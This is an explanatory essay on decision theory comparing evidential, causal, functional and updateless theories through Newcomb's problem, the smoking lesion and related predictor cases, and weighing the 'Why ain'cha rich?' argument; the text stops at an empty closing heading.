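# Does a decision theory need revision if its followers lose in Newcomb's problem, or in problems where they might never have existed?

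## What is a predictor problem, and what do the main decision theories say about it?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it can't be certain what will follow from its choice. Its main schools agree about most ordinary decisions but disagree about predictor problems, also called Newcomb-style problems, in which someone has predicted your choice and set part of your situation based on that prediction. The prediction might determine how much money is in a box or, in stranger versions, whether you exist at all.

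In such problems, some theories foreseeably leave their followers worse off than people who choose differently. Philosophers dispute whether that is a fault in the theory or just bad luck. The answer depends on what an agent should expect from an act, so we begin with how decision theorists calculate such expectations.

### Expected utility, and two ways to read it

An outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants it, all things considered. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely the agent thinks something is. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability if the agent performs the act.

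The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces the idea through a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. Suppose, for illustration, that passing is worth 100 to him and failing 0, and that the effort of studying subtracts 10 whether or not he passes. He thinks he has an 80% chance of passing if he studies and 30% if he doesn't.

- Studying: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70
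- Not studying: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30

So he should study. But he might reason that he is either going to pass or going to fail, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases. If he is going to pass, he gets 90 by studying and 100 by staying in bed. If he is going to fail, he gets −10 by studying and 0 by staying in bed.

The mistake is that whether he passes depends on whether he studies. "Whatever happens" reasoning is safe only when what happens does not depend on the act, so the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires the states in any decision table to be independent of the acts.

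"Depends", though, can refer to either causation or evidence. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, you should think heads somewhat more likely on the next toss, because the coin may well favour heads. The first result is evidence about the second but doesn't cause it. For the student, the two kinds of dependence go together, since studying both causes a pass and is evidence of one. Two rival theories disagree about which kind matters when the two differ.

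Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the highest expected utility, supposing you learn that you perform it. It uses ordinary conditional probabilities, so the probability of a state S given an act A is P(S and A) divided by P(A). Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. A follower of CDT therefore holds fixed the probability of anything the act cannot influence. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who drew the distinction in 1978, described the expected utility used in EDT as a measure of how auspicious an act is, or how good the news of it would be, and the one used in CDT as a measure of how effective the act is at bringing about good outcomes.

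### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case in which the two theories recommend different choices, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The version here comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper that treats one dollar as one unit of utility.

You stand in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only Box B (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases has already forecast your choice. She put $1,000,000 in Box B if she predicted you would take only Box B, and left it empty if she predicted you would take both, and she can no longer change what is inside.

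| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only Box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In EDT, your choice counts as evidence about what is in Box B. If the 99% holds for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, you should be 99% confident that Box B is full if you learn that you one-box, and 99% confident that it is empty if you learn that you two-box.

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
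- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An EDT agent one-boxes because the expected payoff given that choice is much higher. With these prizes, one-boxing comes out ahead whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, which is barely better than a coin toss.

To apply CDT, let q be the probability you assign to Box B being full. Your choice can't change whether the money is already in the box, so q is the same in both calculations.

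- One-boxing: q × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q. Someone who thinks the box is almost certainly full (q = 0.99) calculates an expected $991,000 from two-boxing and $990,000 from one-boxing. Someone who knows she is a two-boxer, and so puts q at 0.01, calculates $11,000 and $10,000.

A two-boxer who follows CDT and an observer who follows EDT can agree that two-boxing will bring her about $11,000. They disagree about the value of one-boxing, which she doesn't do. The observer values it at $990,000, because people who one-box nearly always find the million. She values it at $10,000, because Box B is probably empty and taking only that box wouldn't change that.

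### Dominance against expected value

The case for two-boxing doesn't depend on probabilities. One act dominates another if it turns out at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. In the table, two-boxing pays $1,000 more whether Box B is full or empty, so it dominates one-boxing, and by this reasoning you should take both boxes.

The one-boxer argues from expected value. A predictor this reliable makes your choice excellent evidence about what is in Box B, and a person deciding what to do should use all the evidence she has. The one-boxer can reply to the dominance argument that it makes the same mistake as the exam student, who reasons "whatever happens" about something that varies with what he does. The two-boxer answers that studying raises the student's chance of passing by causing him to know more, whereas leaving $1,000 on the table has no effect on Box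 B. Both sides accept that dominance reasoning requires states that are independent of the acts. They disagree about whether causal independence is enough, and the payoff table doesn't settle that.

Nozick presented Newcomb's problem as a conflict between two plausible principles, dominance and the maximisation of expected utility. In a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested resolving the conflict by calculating expected utility with the probability of the conditional "if you were to one-box, the box would be full", instead of the probability that the box is full given that you one-box. Because your act doesn't cause the prediction, the conditional is exactly as probable as the box being full, and expected utility then favours two-boxing, as dominance does. Gibbard and Harper developed this suggestion into a version of CDT.

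Yudkowsky and Soares object that dominance in this sense gives CDT no independent support. Anyone who says that two-boxing is better "holding the contents fixed" is already imagining the alternatives as a causal decision theorist does. If you instead imagine the prediction changing with the choice, one-boxing is the dominant act. They are right, but the $990,000 depends just as much on EDT's way of imagining the alternatives.

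Making the predictor infallible does not break the deadlock, because the causal argument for two-boxing does not depend on the predictor's occasional errors. With an infallible predictor, only two outcomes can occur. One-boxers get a million dollars and two-boxers get a thousand, and some philosophers think that makes one-boxing plainly rational. The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagrees, because a one-boxer, though now certain to get her million, would still have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both boxes.

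Causal decision theorists also accept that one-boxers, as a group, end up far richer, which is the starting point of the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. But they argue that the predictor rewards irrationality. To support this, they point to a second case, where the same evidential reasoning looks much less attractive.

### The smoking lesion

In one problem, smoking does not cause lung cancer. Instead, a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. You can't tell whether you have the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Should you smoke?

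The lesion causes both smoking and a harm, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. If smokers have the lesion and abstainers lack it, the arithmetic is the same as in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent expects $990,000 if it abstains and $11,000 if it smokes, so it abstains. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking adds $1,000 whether or not it has the lesion.

Here most people side with CDT. Abstaining protects nobody in this scenario. The abstainer gives up a pleasure to avoid a bad sign, which Lewis called "managing the news". Gibbard and Harper argue that if abstaining is silly, so is one-boxing, because in both problems a process your act cannot affect settles whether you get the big prize, and you choose whether to take a sure $1,000 on top.

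Defenders of EDT can reply with the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. A lesion that makes people smoke presumably works through their desires. An agent who notices her own craving already has the evidence about the lesion, so whether she smokes gives her no further evidence. Her probability of cancer is then the same whichever act she supposes, and EDT permits her to smoke. But Eells's reasoning also applies to Newcomb's problem, which is a difficulty for anyone who likes EDT because it favours one-boxing. If an agent's beliefs and desires are the common cause of her choice and the prediction, and she knows what they are, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

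Yudkowsky and Soares reject EDT, but they concede that the example is "badly confused". The agent has to be ignorant of her own desires. And if everyone around her followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so the correlation she fears would not exist. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers replace the case with others that make the same point, such as XOR blackmail, by Soares and Benja Fallenstein.

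In XOR blackmail, you have heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to your house. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends you a letter asking for $1,000. She sends it only if either the house is sound and you will pay, or the house is infested and you won't. Once the letter has arrived, paying proves that the house is sound, so an EDT agent pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there are termites. The tickle defence doesn't apply, because no craving is involved and knowing your own mind perfectly doesn't help. This seems a better reason to worry about EDT than the lesion problem does.

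### Functional and updateless decision theory

If the lesion and the predictor really are parallel, the options are to one-box and abstain or to two-box and smoke. Many people would like to one-box and smoke, and Yudkowsky and Soares defend that combination with a thought experiment. Suppose we offer a CDT agent two binding commitments in advance, one to one-box, which takes effect before the predictor makes its forecast, and one never to smoke. The agent will readily accept the first, since it causes the predictor to fill the box, and refuse the second, since it does nothing for the agent's health. So the two cases differ even by causal standards. They differ, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, because the predictor has a model of how the agent decides and the lesion doesn't.

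Functional decision theory (FDT) is their attempt to turn this difference into a rule. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or accurately models that procedure. It asks which output would have the best results, while a CDT agent asks which single physical act would.

Wei Dai (2009) gave the first version of what became updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent could make. A follower of UDT chooses the policy with the highest expected utility by its prior, the probabilities it assigns before taking any observation into account, and sticks to that policy whatever it then observes.

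FDT and UDT agents both one-box when the predictor models their decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator influences the other, but if one displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other, and it makes no sense to imagine only one of them giving a different sum. Similarly, an FDT agent who imagines two-boxing also imagines a predictor who foresaw it, so it calculates the same expected payoffs as EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. A UDT agent compares policies and chooses one-boxing because a competent predictor rewards that policy.

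An FDT agent smokes because the lesion does not depend on any calculation of hers, so when she imagines abstaining, her chance of having the lesion stays the same. Similarly, she would have no reason to leave the $1,000 behind if the forecaster, instead of modelling her decision, filled the boxes by checking for an inherited marker that happened to be common among one-boxers.

One difficulty for FDT is that its agents must reason about what would follow from logical impossibilities. If a procedure in fact outputs "one-box", then its outputting "two-box" is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equalling something other than 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists. They consider the problem technical and point out that mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions.

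*You're in Newcomb's Box*, another LessWrong post (HonoreDB, 2011), describes a choice between taking two boxes that each hold $100 and taking only Box B. Before you choose, you learn that a god called Prometheus, who is a very good but imperfect forecaster, looked through blueprints for possible people and created only those he predicted would take Box B alone. You must decide whether to leave the other $100, given that you already exist and nothing you do now will change that.

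## Does ending up poorer show that a decision theory is wrong?

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers leave with $990,000 on average and two-boxers with $11,000. CDT agents two-box, so they foreseeably end up far poorer than EDT agents. According to the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, this is evidence that CDT is wrong.

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, call it the best-known argument for EDT. Their version has four steps:

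1. One-boxing brings a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT commits anyone who faces the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

They conclude that if everyone knows which choice will do better on average, it is rational to make that choice. The second step keeps luck out of the argument. A lottery winner ends up rich too, but nobody could have foreseen her win, so her wealth doesn't show that buying the ticket was wise.

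Two-boxers accept the first two steps. They also accept the third, if it means that people who one-box end up richer than people who two-box. But they deny that the fourth step follows, because it is about the options open to one person standing in front of the boxes. It follows only if $990,000 is the right estimate of what she would get by one-boxing, and a CDT agent who expects to two-box would estimate $10,000.

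### The causal reply

Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answered for the two-boxers that "we never were given any choice about whether to have a million". Box B was already empty when the typical two-boxer chose, so she could have $1,000 or nothing, and she took the $1,000. Gibbard and Harper had made the same point three years earlier, arguing that if someone predicts behaviour very well and richly rewards people expected to be irrational, then irrational people will get rich. Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" them, so that nobody would think the irrational act brings about the money.

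Lewis reluctantly concluded that one-boxers don't have to agree that a predictor could pay people for being irrational. This is surprising, because such a predictor seems possible whatever rationality turns out to be.

Suppose the predictor has been putting a million in Box B for people she expected to choose irrationally by CDT's standard. She then switches to people she expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standard, and announces the change. Which choice is irrational by EDT's standard under the new policy?

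- Suppose it is one-boxing. Then one-boxers find the million, so one-boxing is excellent evidence of a full box and EDT recommends it after all.
- Suppose it is two-boxing. Then two-boxers find the million, and EDT recommends two-boxing.
- Suppose the two choices tie. Then she never leaves a million for anyone, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more and they don't tie.

The new problem is impossible because every case ends in contradiction. Once an EDT agent knows which choice goes with the big prize, that choice is rational by her standard, so she can never foresee that irrational people will get the million and rational people won't. A CDT agent does foresee this in Newcomb's problem. Lewis called the result a standoff, since two-boxers deny that the one-boxers' wealth proves anything, one-boxers disagree, and both positions are consistent.

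### Envying someone's choice

Yudkowsky thinks the causal reply misdescribes what the predictor rewards. In the blog post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, he imagines two beings who would be unfair. One rewards people born with a certain gene, whatever they choose. The other rewards people who list their options in English and pick the last one alphabetically, and gives nothing to people who pick the same option for a different reason. Newcomb's predictor cares only about what you will choose, not how you reach that choice, so any reasoning that ends in one-boxing earns the million.

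Yudkowsky criticizes a passage by the causal decision theorist James Joyce, in which a two-boxer called Rachel admits that she wishes she were more like Irene, a one-boxer. Joyce sees no inconsistency, because Rachel is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Yudkowsky replies that you can sensibly envy someone's genes, but if all you envy is her choice, you should make that choice yourself. He compares the causal theorist to someone who complains that people who refuse to jump off cliffs have an unfair advantage over people who jump.

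The cliff comparison assumes that Rachel could get the kind of full box she envies by choosing as Irene does, but the two sides disagree about that. Someone at the edge of a cliff can stay safe by not jumping, whereas if Rachel's box is already empty, she will leave with nothing if she copies Irene.

A CDT agent would commit itself to one-boxing before the forecast. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that followed CDT and could rewrite its own code would therefore turn itself into a one-boxer if it expected to meet the predictor. This is awkward for CDT, but it isn't a contradiction, because the AI rewrites itself while that can still affect the forecast. You need a further argument to show that the best action must be the one that the best kind of agent to become would take.

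### Different menus

Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates the causal complaint in a blog post also called *Why ain'cha rich?*. He imagines giving a dinner for decision theorists. Guests with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those with a record of endorsing EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT guests eat much better, but this is obviously no evidence of which theory is right. Similarly, a one-boxer who got a million was choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while a two-boxer who got a thousand was choosing between nothing and $1,000.

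Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, gives an example closer to the original. The boxes are the same, but the million goes to people whom a reliable observer judged to have blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and usually gets $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue ends up much richer despite giving up $1,000 every time. An EDT agent who knows her own eye colour would also take both boxes, so the example isn't a counterexample to EDT, but it does show that the person who ends up richer didn't necessarily choose better.

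Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. On this account, one-boxers get rich because they have that property, just as Blue gets rich because of blue eyes.

A one-boxer can answer that her own disposition determined which options she was offered. Newcomb's predictor goes by the choice you are about to make, whereas Schwarz's host goes by what his guests have endorsed in the past, and eye colour has nothing to do with how anyone decides. In Gallow's (2019) *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer, Erica says "I'm making those opportunities for myself by deciding to one-box".

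Chloe asks Erica to imagine playing many rounds. One-boxing in the first round doesn't cause the predictor to expect one-boxing in the second; if it did, Chloe would one-box too. So the predictor could make all the forecasts before the first round. When Erica first chooses, she already faces a series of either mostly full or mostly empty boxes, and she can't change which. Erica concedes that she doesn't create her opportunities, but she still wants to give herself evidence that her boxes are mostly full.

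An FDT agent could resist Wells's argument for longer than Erica does. If the predictor models her decision procedure, she thinks that deciding to one-box determines which options she has. She would accept Wells's comparison with blue eyes only if the predictor's scan picked up some incidental trait. So the comparison is much better for some predictors than for others.

In *Frankfurt Cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) also attacks the claim that two-boxers never had the opportunity to get more, comparing it with a famous kind of example about free will. In these examples, someone does something on his own initiative, unaware that a bystander would have forced him to do it if he had been about to do anything else. Philosophers who use these examples typically say that he had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this can't also use lack of opportunity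 to defend two-boxing. This is a problem for two-boxers who accept the usual verdict on the free will examples, but others can reject that verdict.

### Who faces the same choice?

Comparing what people earn is informative only if they face the same choice, and people disagree about what counts as the same choice. Schwarz describes three standards, which give different winners in Newcomb's problem and in a variant where both boxes are transparent, so you see whether the million is there before you choose.

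| Two people face the same choice if they share | Box B opaque | Both boxes transparent |
|---|---|---|
| the same information when they choose | One-boxers do better | Two-boxers do better |
| the same facts outside their causal control | Two-boxers do better | Two-boxers do better |
| the same set-up, whatever they see in the boxes | One-boxers do better | One-boxers do better |

Ahmed uses the first standard, which suits EDT. Schwarz uses the second, which suits CDT, and attributes something like the third to supporters of FDT. He admits that he can't justify his own standard without assuming that causal control is what matters, but he thinks the other standards have the same problem. In his view, "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments between decision theories always beg the question.

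That seems right if the argument is meant as a proof. You have to pick a standard before you can say who did better, and picking a standard is very close to picking a theory. Someone who hasn't taken a side may still feel that it's absurd to leave with $1,000 when the person next to her has a million. But that feeling isn't a very reliable guide either, as a short play by the philosopher Adam Elga illustrates.

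*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) describes a Professor Causey who keeps sticking his finger into electrical outlets and getting painful shocks. Each outlet scans his brain as he approaches. If it predicts that he will touch it, it shocks him if he does and would shock him more severely if he didn't. If it predicts that he won't, it gives no shock and plays a pleasant tune if he touches it anyway. Touching is better in both cases, so a CDT agent touches every outlet and gets a shock every time, while cats and first-year students walk past unharmed.

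Professor Evidentia is about to shock a visitor because she thinks it is for the visitor's own good. A week earlier, a device scanned her brain and gave the visitor twenty shocks if it predicted that she would not give this one. Shocking the visitor now is therefore strong evidence that the twenty shocks never happened. When the visitor tries to tell her whether they did, she covers her ears, because if she knew the answer, she would see no reason to give the shock and wouldn't do it.

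Both professors look mad, yet Elga thinks that the two problems differ only in superficial details, and almost no decision theorist holds a view on which both professors are irrational. He guesses that these details mislead us in at least one case. For instance, we may not fully believe that the outlets differ from ordinary ones. If so, we should check our sense that a poor two-boxer must have done something stupid by looking at cases where the same sense counts against EDT.

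### A fair coin and a light

If unequal opportunities spoil the comparison, we could try comparing only people who had equal ones. Wells begins with a box that contains either a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, depending on the toss of a fair coin. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Over many months, people who take it for free gain $1,000 a month on average and people who pay for it lose $2,000. Everyone has the same chance of the cheque, so the second group does worse only because of its choices.

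He then adds a predictor, who doesn't change anyone's chance of getting the cheque. After the toss, she predicts whether you will pay for the box and sets a light.

- If the box holds the cheque and she expects you to take it for free, she turns the light on.
- If the box holds the invoice and she expects you to pay, she turns the light off.
- Otherwise, she tosses a second coin to decide.

You can look at the light for free before you choose, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. An EDT agent pays, though it seems odd that anyone would.

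Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent looks. If the light is on and she pays for the box, the predictor must have expected her to pay, and after that prediction the light comes on only if the cheque is inside. So if she pays, she is certain to gain $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the chance that it contains the cheque is 2/3.

- Pay: $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000
- Take it for free: 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 ≈ $2,667

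If the light is off and she takes the box for free, it must hold the invoice. If she pays, the chance that it holds the cheque is 1/3.

- Pay: 1/3 × $3,000 − 2/3 × $7,000 ≈ −$3,667
- Take it for free: −$4,000

So she would pay for the box whatever she saw, and she knows it. But before she looks, the box is equally likely to hold the cheque or the invoice whether or not she pays for it, so she expects paying to lose her $2,000 on average. She would rather pay the fee to stay ignorant and then take the box for free. A CDT agent has no such reason to avoid looking, because the contents don't depend on her and taking the box for free is $3,000 better whether the light is on or off.

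| What the agent does | Cheque | Invoice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks, then takes the box for free (CDT) | $6,000 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |
| Pays the fee, then takes the box for free (EDT) | $4,000 | −$6,000 | −$1,000 |
| Looks, then pays for the box | $3,000 | −$7,000 | −$2,000 |

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If she is right 99% of the time, an EDT agent who sees the light on still expects about $2,900 from paying and about $2,700 from taking the box for free.

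Wells concludes that EDT agents are poor here because they choose badly. An EDT agent might object that she would do just as well as the CDT agent if she could bind herself to look and then take the box for free. Wells replies that the CDT agent can't bind herself either, so this inability can't explain why only the EDT agent loses money.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which EDT agents do worse than CDT agents with the same opportunities. He finds four possible problems in Wells's example and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. He also offers his own case in which, he says, CDT agents have the same opportunities for making money as EDT agents but end up worse off.

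Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, says part of Ahmed's complaint is that the two agents start with different evidence. The EDT agent knows that she will reason as an EDT agent once she has seen the light, and the CDT agent knows that she won't, so they expect different things to happen if they look. Weatherson replies that the agents' expectations also differ in Newcomb's problem, where an EDT agent expects a full box and a CDT agent expects an empty one. If different beliefs about their own choices make Wells's comparison unfair, they also make the comparison in Newcomb's problem unfair, and one-boxers rely on that comparison. This is a good reply, because an EDT agent who rejects Wells's comparison on these grounds also has to give up the original argument against CDT.

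### Betting on baseball

Arntzenius (2008) turned the argument against EDT before Wells did. In his example, from *No Regrets*, the Yankees and the Red Sox play a series of baseball games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Before each game you must make one of two bets.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 |

But first, a perfect predictor tells you whether you are going to win your bet.

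Suppose the predictor tells an EDT agent that she will win her bet. The agent reasons that she will get $2 if she bets on the Red Sox and only $1 if she bets on the Yankees. If the predictor tells her that she will lose, the Red Sox bet costs her $1 and the Yankees bet $2. So she always bets on the Red Sox, who usually lose, and her average result is 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1, a loss of 70 cents a game. Arntzenius argued that a CDT agent thinks the predictor's message has no bearing on who wins the game, so he bets on the Yankees every time and gains an average of 70 cents.

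Ahmed and Price object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of bets, and that the example is subtly incoherent. Wells, who opposes EDT, agrees that Arntzenius's argument fails and explains the problem with the average. Among people who have heard that they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox get more, and among people who have heard that they will lose, those who bet on the Red Sox lose less. EDT agents look worse only if you mix the two groups, but each agent already knows which group she is in when she bets. Schwarz isn't satisfied by this defence. It sorts people by what they know when they choose, which is the first of the three standards in the table above, and a CDT supporter has no reason to accept that standard.

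A second difficulty doesn't depend on that dispute. Arntzenius assumes in a note that the CDT agent has no beliefs about which bet he will make. Suppose instead that the agent knows himself fairly well and hears that he will lose. If he expects to bet on the Yankees, he should expect them to lose, which makes the Red Sox the better bet, but if he expects to bet on the Red Sox, the Yankees look better. Wells shows that betting on the Yankees has the higher causal expected value only while the agent thinks he is less than one-third likely to do it. A self-aware CDT agent therefore can't count on his 70 cents. Wells's example with the light avoids this problem because CDT favors taking the box for free whatever the agent believes about herself.

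### Wealth created instead of wealth held

Gallow's two-boxer, Chloe, looks for a way to compare long-run earnings that is fair to her. She first suggests asking how someone else would have done in the rounds she expects to face. This comparison favors her in Newcomb's problem, because a one-boxer facing Chloe's mostly empty boxes would earn less than she does. But it fails in a game with two doors.

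The predictor puts $100 behind the door she expects you not to open, and she is right 80% of the time. If you always open the black door, you average $20, while somebody opening the white door in the same rounds would average $80. If you always open the white door, somebody opening the black door would do better by the same amount. By Chloe's test both choices are irrational, although you have to open one of the doors. The test is also unfair in a way Chloe hadn't noticed, because a predictor who is good at forecasting her can't also be good at forecasting someone who chooses differently in the same rounds.

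Chloe ends up comparing how much wealth each person creates instead of how much they have at the end. The wealth you create is what you get in the rounds you expect to face, minus what the other choice would have got you in the same rounds. In this draft of the dialogue, the transparent box holds $10,000 and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Erica averages $900,000 by one-boxing, but she would have averaged $910,000 in her rounds by taking both boxes, so she has destroyed $10,000. Chloe averages $110,000 and has created $10,000. With the doors, each choice destroys $60 on average, so either is permissible.

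The proposal lets two-boxers link rationality to money, but it has a drawback. In another game, envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expects you to take Y and nothing if she expects you to take X. She is right 90% of the time.

| | Average return | What the other envelope would have averaged | Wealth created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take X | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
| Take Y | $20 | $90 | −$70 |

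Chloe says you should take X because it wastes less, even though people who take Y end up with twice as much. Erica finds this silly. Chloe replies that people can predictably end up worse off for being rational, and that the money already in front of you when you choose shouldn't count in your favour.

The table gives one-boxers little reason to change their minds. It counts you as losing whenever the other act would have caused you to have more, so it already assumes the causal way of imagining the alternatives. Gallow's proposal is best read as an account of what two-boxers can mean by success. It lets them say something more definite than that one-boxers were lucky with their predictor, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that success is having the money.

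### When EDT agents end up poorer

Weatherson uses a version of CDT like Gallow's to build a case that doesn't depend on the agents having different beliefs. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A predictor who hasn't seen the coin hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. The player's payoffs, in utility, are as follows.

| Coin and announcement | Predictor guesses right | Predictor guesses wrong |
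|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 28 | 40 |
| Tails, Down | 44 | 0 |

Before the game starts, the predictor also forecasts the player's plan almost without error. If she expects the player to announce Up however the coin lands, she learns nothing from the announcement and guesses at random. If she expects Up for heads and Down for tails, the announcement reveals how the coin landed. If the announcement surprises her, she guesses at random.

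After heads, any rational player announces Up, since Up pays at least 40 and Down pays nothing. After tails, the player's expected payoffs depend on the forecast.

| After tails | Predictor expected Up | Predictor expected Down |
|---|---|---|
| Announce Up | 34 | 40 |
| Announce Down | 22 | 44 |

An EDT agent compares the outcomes in which the predictor is right. After tails, Down is worth 44 and Up 34, so she announces Down. Her announcements therefore always reveal how the coin landed, and she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

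A follower of Gallow's theory compares how much each announcement would gain him. If the predictor expected Up, announcing Up gains him 34 − 22 = 12. If she expected Down, announcing Down gains him only 44 − 40 = 4. So he announces Up after tails as well as heads, and the predictor has to guess. His average is (40 + 400 + 28 + 40) / 4 = 127, three times what the EDT agent gets.

Ahmed's complaint about Wells doesn't apply here. After tails, both agents believe that they would have announced Up after heads, and that the predictor knew it. They have the same evidence but choose differently. Yet Weatherson doesn't want to replace EDT with Gallow's theory on these grounds, since Gallow's follower still loses in Newcomb's problem. He is criticizing the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument itself, by showing that its result can have little to do with the choice in dispute.

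If we replace the 400 with a number x, Gallow's follower averages (108 + x) / 4, while the EDT agent still gets 42, so the EDT agent comes out ahead whenever x is below 60. But x is a payoff for heads. The theories' recommendations differ only after tails, when nobody can get x any more and neither recommendation depends on it. So as long as x is above zero, changing it can change which theory makes you richer, but not what either theory recommends.

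Weatherson's explanation is that both theories judge an act by what can still come of it, whereas the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument is about which theory it would have been best to adopt before the game began. He concludes that supporters of EDT can't coherently use the argument, and he suspects the same of supporters of any theory that judges acts this way. He leaves open whether people who reject this way of judging acts, as some defenders of FDT do, can use it. He thinks their theories face other objections, especially when a generally reliable predictor is known to have made a mistake.

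## By what standard can whole decision theories be compared?

CDT agents end up poor in Newcomb's problem, and EDT agents end up poor in Weatherson's game. Someone who still thinks results are a good test of a theory might suggest looking at more problems, hoping that one theory's followers earn the most in all of them.

No decision theory can do best in every possible problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) point out in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that, whatever theory you follow, someone could set up a problem that pays people simply for following a different one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this applies to FDT too. If a mind reader gives $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT, an FDT agent gets nothing, however well she chooses. Adding up the results over every possible problem wouldn't help either, because for each mind reader who rewards EDT agents we can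 imagine another who fines them.

### Fair problems

The usual remedy is to count only "fair" problems. Roughly, a problem is fair if what you get depends on what you do or would do, not on the theory that led you to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares require that the agent's beliefs are accurate and that "the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand". They add that they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

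This rules out the mind reader, because a CDT agent who behaved exactly like an EDT agent still wouldn't get the million. It also rules out someone who pays you now because she thinks you would two-box in some other problem. They argue that Newcomb's predictor passes the test because she responds only to the choice she expects.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and fines anyone who does the same as the copy. The fine depends only on behaviour, but the FDT agent pays it every time, while a CDT agent might escape it. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should compare this FDT agent with a CDT agent who is fined for doing the same as a copy of himself. That seems sensible here, but they don't know how to find the matching problem in general, or whether one always exists.

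The word "depends" causes more trouble. Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that it means something different in each theory. He wrote the piece to explain why he wasn't persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, which he had refereed for a philosophy journal.

If "depends" means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because what you get depends partly on what is already in Box B, which you can't control. So a CDT supporter can accept the fairness condition and still refuse to count the two-boxers' losses against CDT.

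If it means evidential dependence, Newcomb's problem is fair, but EDT agents will often do better than FDT agents. For example, if the forecaster bases predictions on an inherited marker, an EDT agent takes only Box B and expects to find the million in it. An FDT agent takes both boxes, and if the marker predicts her behaviour as well as it predicts anyone else's, she will probably find Box B empty.

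A supporter of FDT needs a functional reading, which lets the outcome depend on what your decision procedure outputs wherever anyone runs or models it. Schwarz can "vaguely see" a reading on which FDT agents do better in the long run in many fair problems, though not all. But he thinks this reading is tailored to FDT, and that nobody has an independent standard by which FDT always wins.

He seems to be right. The fairness condition is still useful, because on all three readings it excludes cases where someone pays people simply for following a particular decision theory. But it can't settle who wins in Newcomb's problem, where the theories disagree about what depends on what.

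### Acts, policies and agents

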